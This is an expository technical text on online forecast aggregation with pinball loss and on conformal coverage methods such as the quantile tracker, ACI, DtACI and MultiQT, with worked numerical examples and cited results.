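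The learner rarely knows m or T. V'yugin and Trunov (2018), in *Online Aggregation of Unbounded Losses Using Shifting Experts with Confidence*, let the share fall as 1/t. For bounded losses and a rate proportional to 1/√t, their regret is of order (m + 1)(√T ln T + √(T ln N)), which grows in proportion to the number of switches rather than its square root. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, tunes the share automatically for logarithmic loss. This tuning adds no more loss than estimating one unknown probability would, but the method must store about NT numbers.

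*Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) keeps weights from vanishing by imposing a minimum weight directly rather than by sharing, and it obtains a bound of the same order.

WAAQR has the same weakness as the WAA, since it also weights formulas by their total past loss. Online gradient descent with a constant rate doesn't, because its next step depends only on its current coefficients and the latest gradient. If the learner keeps its coefficients within distance U of zero, its regret against a moving formula that stays within the same distance is at most

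(U² + 4UP)/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

where P is the total distance that the formula's coefficients move and G is the largest gradient length (author's derivation).

### Discounting old losses

A simpler idea is to let old losses fade. Chernov and Zhdanov replace each expert's total loss by

L_t(i) = βL_{t−1}(i) + ℓ_t(i),

with a discount factor β below 1, and compute exponential weights from these totals. They count the learner's own loss in the same way. For convex losses of at most L, including the pinball loss, the learner's discounted loss exceeds any expert's by at most

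L √(ln N/(1 − β))

after every round. No discounted total can exceed L/(1 − β), so no lead can either. With β = 0.98, this limit is 50 rounds' worth of loss. In the example, B overtakes A 31 rounds after the change, and it would have needed only 35 if A had been right for a million rounds.

| | WAA | Fixed share | Discounting, β = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round in which B's weight reaches half | 201 | 122 | 132 |
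| Total loss over 1,000 rounds | 102 | 26 | 33 |
| Total loss if the outcome is always 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 1.2 |

These are the author's calculations. In the last row, discounting adds almost no loss in stable conditions, but only because A is always right. If outcomes are instead random, with A wrong in 45% of rounds and B in 55%, A's discounted lead has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so B is ahead about 16% of the time, however long the game lasts. On average, B keeps about 28% of the weight, which adds 0.028 per round to the learner's loss. The WAA would soon give A almost all the weight, since A's undiscounted lead grows like 0.1t and its standard deviation only like √t.

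The guarantee has the same limitation. The permitted excess per round of memory is L√((1 − β) ln N), which does not shrink over time. A longer memory reduces it but slows the response to change.

Chernov and Zhdanov also let the discount factor vary. If conditions change at a known time, for instance because a new wind farm comes into service, the learner can keep β = 1 in ordinary rounds and lower it sharply at that moment. This acts as a partial restart and has no drawback in earlier rounds.

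### Experts that sleep

Some experts forecast only under certain conditions. A model of winter demand, for example, may not be useful in July. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues call such experts specialists, which are awake when they forecast and asleep when they don't. The learner averages the forecasts of the awake experts, updates only their weights, and rescales these weights so that their sum is the same as before the update.

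*Sleeping Experts in On-line Prediction* (Kalnishkan, 2014) presents the idea in another way, due to Chernov and Vovk. A sleeping expert adopts the learner's forecast, so the two have the same loss. These losses cancel in the regret, leaving only the rounds in which the expert was awake. For mixable losses, the regret over those rounds is at most (ln N)/η.

The argument also works for the WAA with pinball loss. If each sleeping expert is assigned the average forecast of the awake ones, the average over all experts stays the same. The regret over an expert's awake rounds is then at most L√(T ln N), where T is still the total number of rounds (author's derivation). This guarantee is weak for specialists who are rarely awake. With three experts, L = 0.9 and 5,000 rounds, the bound is 67, which allows an average excess loss of 0.27 per awake round for an expert who is awake in 250 rounds and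 0.013 for one who is always awake.

Allowing experts to sleep adds no loss if every expert is always awake, because the method is then the ordinary one. It also lets the learner add a new model during the game by treating it as having been asleep until then, so the model starts with the learner's past loss. In the two-expert example, a new copy of B that joined in round 101 would start with a past loss of about 1 instead of 100.

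Freund and colleagues handle switching by creating one specialist for every expert and every possible interval of rounds, and they show that N weights are enough to compute the result. For logarithmic loss and k intervals, the extra loss is roughly k ln(N/k) + 2k ln T. The learner doesn't need k or T as inputs, but its extra loss includes about 2 ln T even when a single expert is best throughout.

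Kalnishkan's slides report a test of forecasting the volatility implied by the price of the next option trade. Each expert covered a group of neighbouring strike prices (the prices at which the options can be exercised) and slept, making no forecast, when a trade's strike price was outside that group. On three data sets of 8,500 to 13,000 trades, the results were comparable to a regression on a moving window of past data. The experts with the widest groups did poorly on their own, but adding them to the others lowered the loss.

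An expert can also be partly awake. V'yugin and Trunov give each forecast a confidence between 0 and 1, which multiplies the expert's weight in that round. In their 2018 tests on electricity demand, experts with gradual confidence levels did better than experts that were either fully awake or fully asleep.

### One wild forecast

If forecasts have no limit, the learner's loss can be arbitrarily large even in a single round. Suppose B has done badly and has a weight of only 0.001. In the next round, A forecasts 0 and B forecasts 1,000,000, so the weighted average is 1,000. If q = 0.9 and the outcome is 0, A loses nothing and the learner loses 100. If B had forecast a billion, the learner would have lost 100,000.

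This is the pinball version of a counterexample by Kalnishkan and Vyugin. The weights depend only on past rounds, so however small a forecaster's positive weight is, an extreme enough forecast can still give the mixture a large loss. Their argument applies to any rule that averages forecasts with such weights when the loss is unbounded.

Large outcomes don't cause this problem under the pinball loss, because the distance between two forecasts limits the difference between their losses. An insurer whose claims have no upper limit can therefore use the WAA with its usual bound if the forecasts stay within a known range. This argument fails under squared error, because the difference between two forecasts' losses grows with the outcome.

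If neither forecasts nor outcomes have a limit, any regret bound must depend on how far apart the forecasts turn out to be. For example, if two experts forecast 0 and D in the first round, then whatever the learner forecasts, at least one of the outcomes 0 and D gives it a regret of at least q(1 − q)D (author's derivation).

### Clipping

If all outcomes lie in a known interval [A, B], clipping the experts' forecasts to it, as WAAQR does, never increases their loss. If an outcome falls outside the interval, clipping can increase an expert's loss by up to q times the outcome's distance above B, or 1 − q times its distance below A. The usual regret bound grows by the sum of these amounts (author's derivation). With q = 0.9 and B = 200, one outcome of 500 adds at most 270 to the bound.

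Kalnishkan and Vyugin use a more general form of clipping for unbounded losses with finitely many outcomes. For every ε > 0, the learner can replace each forecast with one whose loss has a fixed limit and is at most ε higher on every outcome. Under logarithmic loss, for example, keeping probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 limits the loss to 4.6 and raises it by at most about 0.01. The regret is then at most C√T + εT, where C increases as ε falls. To remove the εT term, the learner restarts the WAA in longer and longer blocks with smaller and smaller ε. The regret then grows more slowly than T, but the theorem gives no rate.

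This repair doesn't extend to the pinball loss with unlimited outcomes, because no single forecast has a bounded loss on all of them.

### Learning rates that adapt to the losses

Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2025), in *Online Algorithm for Aggregating Experts' Predictions with Unbounded Quadratic Loss*, avoid the need for a known limit under squared error. Their learning rate is 1/(2B_t²). The learner raises B_t whenever the forecasts are more than B_t apart or a loss turns out larger than B_t². The regret is at most

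4(2 ln N + 1) × (largest loss of any expert so far).

For three experts and a largest loss of 1, the bound is 12.8. A learner who knew that limit in advance could guarantee a bound of 2.2 with a weighted average. A single loss of 100 raises the bound to about 1,280 and permanently lowers the learning rate.

The proof relies on the curvature of squared error, so the bound doesn't carry over to the pinball loss. But the idea of adapting the rate does. The learner sees the experts' forecasts before it commits to its own, so it knows their spread D_t (the highest minus the lowest) in time to set the rate. With M = max(q, 1 − q) and

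η_t = 2√(ln N) / (M √(D₁² + … + D_t²)),

the regret is at most M√(ln N (D₁² + … + D_T²)), and the learner needs no limit in advance (author's derivation). If the spread is always B − A, this equals the WAA's bound, so adapting the rate costs nothing in stable conditions.

A wild forecast can still increase the learner's loss. In the counterexample, a spread of 1,000,000 makes the rate almost zero, and the two experts return to nearly equal weights. The learner then forecasts about 500,000 and loses 50,000 if the outcome is 0, compared with 100 under the old weights. But if B's forecast turns out to be right, the learner loses 450,000 instead of 899,000.

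AdaHedge sets its rate from past rounds only, so it would keep the old weights and lose 100. Its rate would then fall to about 0.007, and an expert would need a lead of 100 units to double its weight relative to another's (author's calculation). V'yugin and Trunov's 2018 method combines AdaHedge with fixed share and has a version for convex losses, including the pinball loss. Its bound contains the largest gap between the experts' losses in any round, multiplied by a factor that depends on T and the number of switches.

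The version of Bernstein Online Aggregation that Berrisch and Ziel use for quantiles limits this lasting damage by giving each expert its own learning rate. In the counterexample, B's score is about 1,000 times as large as A's, so the wild forecast lowers B's rate far more than A's (author's observation).

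## Low regret and correct coverage are different guarantees

Forecasts of the 0.9-quantile should be at or above the outcome in 90% of rounds, but none of the regret bounds so far ensures this. Other methods do guarantee coverage, and several of them also use exponential weights.

### A forecast that is always slightly too low

Suppose every outcome is 0 and the learner forecasts −1/√t in round t. Each forecast is too low by 1/√t, so the learner's total pinball loss is

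q(1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T) < 2q√T.

No expert can have a total loss below zero, so the regret against any expert is also less than 2q√T, which is the same order as the WAA's bound. At q = 0.9, the average loss over 10,000 rounds is 0.018. But the outcome is above the forecast in every round, so coverage is 0% for every level q.

A learner can also have correct coverage but a large loss. On the same outcomes, a learner that forecasts 1,000,000 in nine rounds out of ten and −1,000,000 in the tenth has exactly 90% coverage and an average loss of 180,000 (author's construction). Coverage depends only on whether the forecast or the outcome is higher, while the pinball loss also depends on the distance between them.

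Constant outcomes are an extreme case, because a tiny error then changes the coverage completely. If the outcomes are random and have a positive density near the quantile, low regret limits the coverage error, but only loosely. Suppose the outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one of three experts always forecasts the true 0.9-quantile. After 5,000 rounds, the WAA's bound allows an average excess loss of 0.013. A learner that always forecast 0.74 would have this excess loss and 74% coverage (author's calculation).

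*Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) gives an example of a user who needs coverage. A retailer that always stocks up to a 0.95-quantile forecast of weekly demand will run out in at most 5% of weeks if the coverage is correct. Low regret doesn't guarantee this. But coverage isn't enough either, because the retailer could get correct coverage by ordering a vast amount in 19 weeks out of 20 and nothing in the twentieth.

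Users of intervals have the same two needs. Forecasts of the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles form an interval that should contain 80% of outcomes. The two pinball losses add up to 0.1 times the interval's width, plus the distance from the interval to the outcome if the outcome is outside. Low loss therefore favours narrow intervals that miss by little, but it doesn't determine how often they miss.

### The quantile tracker

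Without assumptions about the data, no finite forecast can guarantee coverage in a particular round. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, therefore aim for the right long-run coverage. Their simplest method, the quantile tracker, raises the forecast by ηq if the outcome was above it (a miss) and lowers it by η(1 − q) otherwise (a cover). With q = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the forecast rises by 0.09 after a miss and falls by 0.01 after a cover, so nine covers cancel one miss.

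To prove the guarantee, let cov_t be 1 after a cover and 0 after a miss. The update is then

γ_{t+1} = γ_t + η(q − cov_t).

Adding up T updates cancels all the forecasts except the first and last, and rearranging gives

coverage − q = (γ_1 − γ_{T+1})/(ηT).

So the coverage can be far from q only if the forecast has moved a long way. But if the outcomes and the first forecast lie in [A, B], it can't. The forecast rises only after a miss, when it was below B, so it never exceeds B + ηq. It falls only after a cover, when it was at least A, so it never goes below A − η(1 − q). Therefore, on every sequence of outcomes,

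|coverage − q| ≤ (B − A + η max(q, 1 − q))/(ηT).

The learner doesn't need to know A, B or T. For outcomes between 0 and 1, q = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the coverage after 1,000 rounds is between 88.9% and 91.1%.

If every outcome is 0 and the tracker starts at 0, its forecasts soon repeat a ten-round cycle. They fall from 0.08 to 0 in steps of 0.01, covering the outcome nine times, and then reach −0.01, which misses and sends the next forecast back to 0.08. The coverage is exactly 90%, and the average loss is 0.0045 (author's calculation).

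The tracker is also a case of online gradient descent, because each update moves the forecast against the slope of the pinball loss (−q after a miss and 1 − q after a cover) with learning rate η. The usual regret bound therefore applies. The coverage guarantee tightens it, because a learner with the right coverage has an average squared slope of q(1 − q), or 0.09 at q = 0.9, whereas the worst case is 0.81. The regret per round is then at most about

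(B − A)²/(2ηT) + ηq(1 − q)/2.

The table gives both guarantees for q = 0.9, 1,000 rounds and outcomes between 0 and 1 (author's calculation).

| Learning rate η | Coverage error at most, in percentage points | Regret per round at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.051 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

A high learning rate gives excellent coverage but useless forecasts. With η = 10, the regret bound is worse than that of always forecasting 0.9, whose loss never exceeds 0.09 in a round. A learning rate of order 1/√T keeps both the coverage error and the regret per round at order 1/√T.

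The tracker doesn't use signals or experts, but a learner can add it to any other forecaster. The learner announces the other forecast plus an offset, and updates the offset by the tracker's rule. This gives the WAA a coverage guarantee and raises its regret bound only slightly. With three experts, outcomes between 0 and 1, q = 0.9 and 5,000 rounds, an offset that starts at zero and has η = 0.02 raises the bound from 67 to 72. The coverage is then within about one percentage point of 90% on every sequence (author's derivation).

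### Adaptive conformal inference

The tracker simplifies an earlier method from conformal prediction, a way of building intervals from past errors. For a 90% interval, conformal prediction takes roughly the 0.9-quantile of past absolute errors and extends the interval by that amount on either side of a point forecast. If the rounds are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the others. The interval then contains the outcome with about 90% probability, but time series are rarely exchangeable.

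Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct such intervals by changing the nominal level. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), uses the p_t-quantile of past errors in round t, where p_1 is usually q and

p_{t+1} = p_t + η(q − cov_t).

With q = 0.9 and η = 0.005, a miss raises the level from 0.9 to 0.9045, and a cover lowers it to 0.8995.

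This is the tracker's update on a different scale. Let β_t be the lowest level at which the interval would have contained the outcome. The interval at level p_t covers the outcome if β_t ≤ p_t, so ACI tracks the q-quantile of the numbers β_t by gradient descent on their pinball loss. These numbers lie between 0 and 1, so the telescoping proof works even if the outcomes are unbounded. When p_t goes above 1, ACI outputs an infinite interval, which always covers the outcome. Starting from a level of 0.9, the coverage is within (0.9 + η)/(ηT) of the target, which is 3.6 percentage points for η = 0.005 and T = 5,000.

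Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target coverage of 90%. A fixed level failed clearly for four of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage for these four over two-year windows always stayed within the range expected if misses were independent and each had a 10% probability. ACI also did well on the other eight.

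*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that ACI controls the realised miss rate over a long period, not the probability of a miss in each round. Its intervals could be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in a crisis. Gibbs and Candès later discussed a related criticism by Bastani and colleagues, that ACI might achieve its coverage merely by reacting to its own mistakes, alternating between levels that are too high and too low. The tracker's cycle on constant outcomes is a harmless example of this behaviour.

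The step size η has a large effect on the intervals. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022) note in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* that the coverage bound favours large steps, but that these often produce infinite intervals. With η = 0.05 and a 90% target, three misses in a row are enough to cause this. Large steps also make intervals needlessly wide when there is nothing to adapt to. For exchangeable normal errors and 99% intervals, steps of 0.03 and 0.05 make the intervals 1.6% and 3.4% longer on average.

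Adapting the level helps when errors persist. In one simulated series where each error was close to the previous one, intervals with a fixed level covered 72.6% of outcomes, while adaptive intervals covered 90% with step size η = 0.01 and 92% with η = 0.05. The best step size depends on how strongly successive errors are related, which a forecaster seldom knows in advance.

### Exponential weights over step sizes

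Expert advice methods can be applied to this problem. Zaffran and colleagues run several copies of ACI with different step sizes and combine their intervals in a method called AgACI. *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), which describes software for these methods, explains that one mixture averages the lower ends of the intervals and another averages the upper ends. Both use Bernstein Online Aggregation because the other mixing rules that Zaffran and colleagues tried gave similar results.

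Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, propose an alternative called DtACI. It runs copies of ACI with eight step sizes, doubling from 0.001 to 0.128. After each outcome, it scores every copy by the pinball loss between the copy's level p_t and the level β_t that would just have covered the outcome. It then updates the copies' exponential weights with a fixed-share step. One version draws a copy at random and uses its level, and another uses the weighted average of the levels.

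DtACI has a regret bound over every window of rounds, whereas AgACI's weights depend on the whole past. In a simulation with three periods, the outcomes' mean jumped by small amounts in the first and third periods and by large amounts in the second. AgACI was slow to increase its step size when the large jumps began and didn't decrease it when they stopped. DtACI adapted to both changes. With no changes, AgACI did slightly better because it could settle on a small step size.

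### Why averaging can ruin coverage

Every copy of ACI has the right coverage in the long run, but an average of the copies may not. Suppose q = 0.9, the outcome is always 5 and there are ten experts (author's construction). In each round, nine experts forecast 10 and one forecasts −50, taking turns at the low forecast, so each expert's coverage is 90%. The equal-weight average is always (90 − 50)/10 = 4, which is below the outcome, so its coverage is 0%. If the low forecast were −30, the average would be 6 and its coverage would be 100%.

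With the low forecast at −50, the average forecast has a loss of 0.9 per round, while each expert has an average loss of 5.4. Averaging lowers the loss but makes the coverage much worse. Because the pinball loss is convex, the loss of the average forecast is never more than the average of the experts' losses. No similar inequality holds for coverage, which jumps from 0 to 1 when the forecast reaches the outcome.

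Choosing one expert at random avoids this problem. The expected coverage in each round is the weighted average of the experts' coverages, which gives the right long-run coverage if the weights are constant. If the weights change, they may tend to be high for experts that are about to miss, which would make the long-run coverage wrong.

Gibbs and Candès prove long-run coverage for the random version of DtACI only when its learning rate and share both fall to zero. They advise against this in practice because it makes the method slower to react to change. With constant settings, they found a small bias in coverage, which they considered unimportant. Their bound is too loose to show that the bias is small. With their eight step sizes and a share of 0.001, one term of the bound alone is 2.3, although a coverage error can't exceed 1 (author's calculation). The averaging version keeps the regret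 bound but has no coverage theorem. The evidence that AgACI has correct long-run coverage is also only empirical.

Jun and Ohn apply their method of mixing complete Bayesian learners to the same problem. Each expert keeps a normal distribution over the interval's half-width, with a fixed standard deviation τ, and updates only the mean. The tracker moves by the same amount after every miss, but this expert moves less after a small one. If it moves up by 0.9 after a large miss, it moves up by only 0.4 when the error equals the mean. As τ goes to zero, its update becomes the ordinary tracker's. Exponential weights with fixed share then combine the experts, using each expert's pinball loss averaged over its distribution.

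Jun and Ohn prove that a single expert has the right coverage in the long run if it draws the half-width at random from its distribution. Their proof for the mixture again requires the learning rate and the share to fall to zero. The theorem doesn't apply to their experiments, which use the mixture's mean instead of a random draw. The mean and a random draw can have different coverage. If the absolute error is always 1 and the target is 90%, an expert's mean settles near 1 + 1.28τ, so the mean covers every outcome while random draws cover 90% (author's calculation). In a simulation where the size of the errors changed abruptly three times, the mixture's overall coverage was closer to 90% than DtACI's when extreme errors were common, and slightly steadier when the errors were normally distributed.

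### Mixing control-based experts

Angelopoulos and colleagues add two corrections to the tracker. The first depends on the running total of coverage errors and becomes very strong when the total is too large, which guarantees long-run coverage even when outcomes are unbounded. The second uses another model to predict the next error from past patterns. Engineers call a system that combines corrections in this way a PID controller. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested theirs on COVID-19 deaths in California, with a coverage target of 80%. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the official combined forecast covered only 20% of outcomes, and the controller raised this to 70%.

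Different settings of a controller can give the same coverage with intervals of different widths. In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) mix many controllers as experts in a method called PID-Expert. An expert's loss is the width of its interval in standard units, plus a penalty λ_t if the interval misses. With a 90% target, λ_t rises by 0.018 when the learner's announced interval misses and falls by 0.002 when it covers, but never goes below zero. Exponential weights with fixed share then determine the average half-width for the next round.

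This method has two separate guarantees. The first bounds the regret over any window for the weighted average of the experts' losses. It doesn't bound the loss of the announced interval, because the penalty for a miss isn't convex. The second follows from adding up the changes in the penalty:

miss rate ≤ 0.1 + λ_T/(0.02T).

This guarantee holds on every sequence but is useful only if λ_T grows more slowly than T. To ensure that, Liu and colleagues assume that whenever the penalty is high enough, the probability of a miss is at least a fixed amount below 10%. This assumption can fail if all the controllers miss together, because a higher penalty then raises all their losses equally and leaves the weights unchanged (author's observation). The guarantee also limits only the number of misses, so intervals that are always too wide would satisfy it.

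One of their simulations shows how changing weights can affect coverage. All 343 controllers covered between 90.1% and 90.9% of outcomes. Following whichever controller had the highest weight covered 89.5%, less than any single controller. PID-Expert's weighted average covered 90.3%.

They also tested PID-Expert on a year of hourly bike-share trips in Washington, DC. The table shows the results for intervals around the average of six point forecasts.

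| Method | Coverage | Mean width in rides per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PID controller | 89.9% | 478 |
| Equal-weight average of controllers | 90.6% | 483 |
| Controller with the highest weight | 89.0% | 441 |
| PID-Expert | 89.6% | 446 |
| DtACI | 89.6% | 446 |
| AgACI | 90.0% | 462 |

PID-Expert's intervals were 6.6% narrower than the standard controller's, with almost the same coverage, but DtACI did equally well. On electricity demand in Ordos, China, PID-Expert's intervals were 1.7–3.3% narrower than the standard controller's, and its results against DtACI and AgACI were mixed.

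A learner that mixes experts can still guarantee coverage on every sequence by adding a tracker to the mixture. The tracker must update its offset according to whether the announced forecast covers the outcome, as it does when added to the WAA.

### Several levels without crossing

The same principle can guarantee coverage at several levels at once. Running a separate tracker for each level usually makes the quantiles cross. When Ding and colleagues did this for 23 levels on 750 series of weekly COVID-19 death forecasts, at least two quantiles crossed in 87% of weeks on average.

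Sorting the forecasts before announcing them never increases the total pinball loss, but it can make the coverage wrong. Suppose the levels are 0.5 and 0.6, both trackers start at 0.45 with η = 1, and the outcome is always 0 (author's construction). The forecasts repeat every ten rounds and cross in six of them. Before sorting, the coverages are exactly 50% and 60%. After sorting, they are 30% and 80%. Each tracker corrects the errors of its own forecast, but when the forecasts cross, sorting swaps them, so the learner announces each tracker's forecast at the other's level.

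Ding and colleagues solve this with the multi-level quantile tracker, or MultiQT. It keeps a hidden offset for each level and runs as follows in each round:

1. Add the hidden offsets to the original forecasts.
2. Replace the results with the closest list that is in increasing order. This step, known as isotonic regression, averages neighbouring forecasts that are out of order.
3. Announce the ordered forecasts. Their differences from the original forecasts are the played offsets.
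4. Observe the outcome. At each level, raise the hidden offset by ηq if the announced forecast missed, and lower it by η(1 − q) if it covered.

On the constant outcomes above, MultiQT has coverages of exactly 50% and 60% (author's calculation). When the hidden forecasts are out of order, MultiQT outputs their average at both levels, so both levels cover or both miss. The hidden offset for 0.6 then rises by 0.1 relative to the offset for 0.5 in every round, until the hidden forecasts are back in order.

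Both parts of the update are necessary. Sorting the output of separate trackers fails because the updates don't use what the learner announced. The usual way to combine gradient descent with a constraint is to continue from the played offsets instead of the hidden ones. This fails because the ordering step erases part of the record of past coverage errors. Ding and colleagues give a counterexample to each method.

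With hidden offsets, the average coverage error again equals the total movement of the offset divided by ηT. Ding and colleagues show that the offsets can't grow faster than √T if the original forecasts' errors are bounded, so the coverage error at every level shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T on any such sequence. But the constants are enormous. With 23 levels from 0.01 to 0.99 and η equal to a tenth of the largest possible error, the bound on the coverage error takes about 106 million weeks, or two million years, to fall to ten percentage points (author's calculation).

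MultiQT also has a regret bound against the best fixed offsets in hindsight. Keeping all offsets at zero is one option, so the bound limits how much worse MultiQT can be than the original forecasts. As with a single tracker, a higher learning rate improves the coverage bound and worsens the regret bound. Balancing the two bounds, the best general result Ding and colleagues prove is that the coverage error and the regret per round both shrink like T^(−1/3). If the original forecast is a single number used at every level, both shrink like T^(−1/2). Whether this faster rate holds in general is an open question.

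In practice, MultiQT performed far better than its bound guarantees. Ding and colleagues applied it to COVID-19 death forecasts by 15 teams for all 50 US states, one to four weeks ahead, over periods of 68 to 152 weeks. Averaged over the states, MultiQT brought coverage closer to the nominal levels for every team and horizon, and most teams ended with a coverage error close to zero. The pinball loss changed little and often fell slightly. These tests used a learning rate that varied with the size of recent errors, whereas the theorem assumes a constant one.

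The results were similar for day-ahead forecasts of wind and solar power at 490 sites in Texas in 2018, with 99 quantile levels. The original wind forecasts were generally too high, and the solar forecasts' ranges were too narrow. MultiQT largely corrected both faults and never increased the pinball loss substantially. It generally reduced the loss greatly for solar power, because the original forecasts had such poor coverage.
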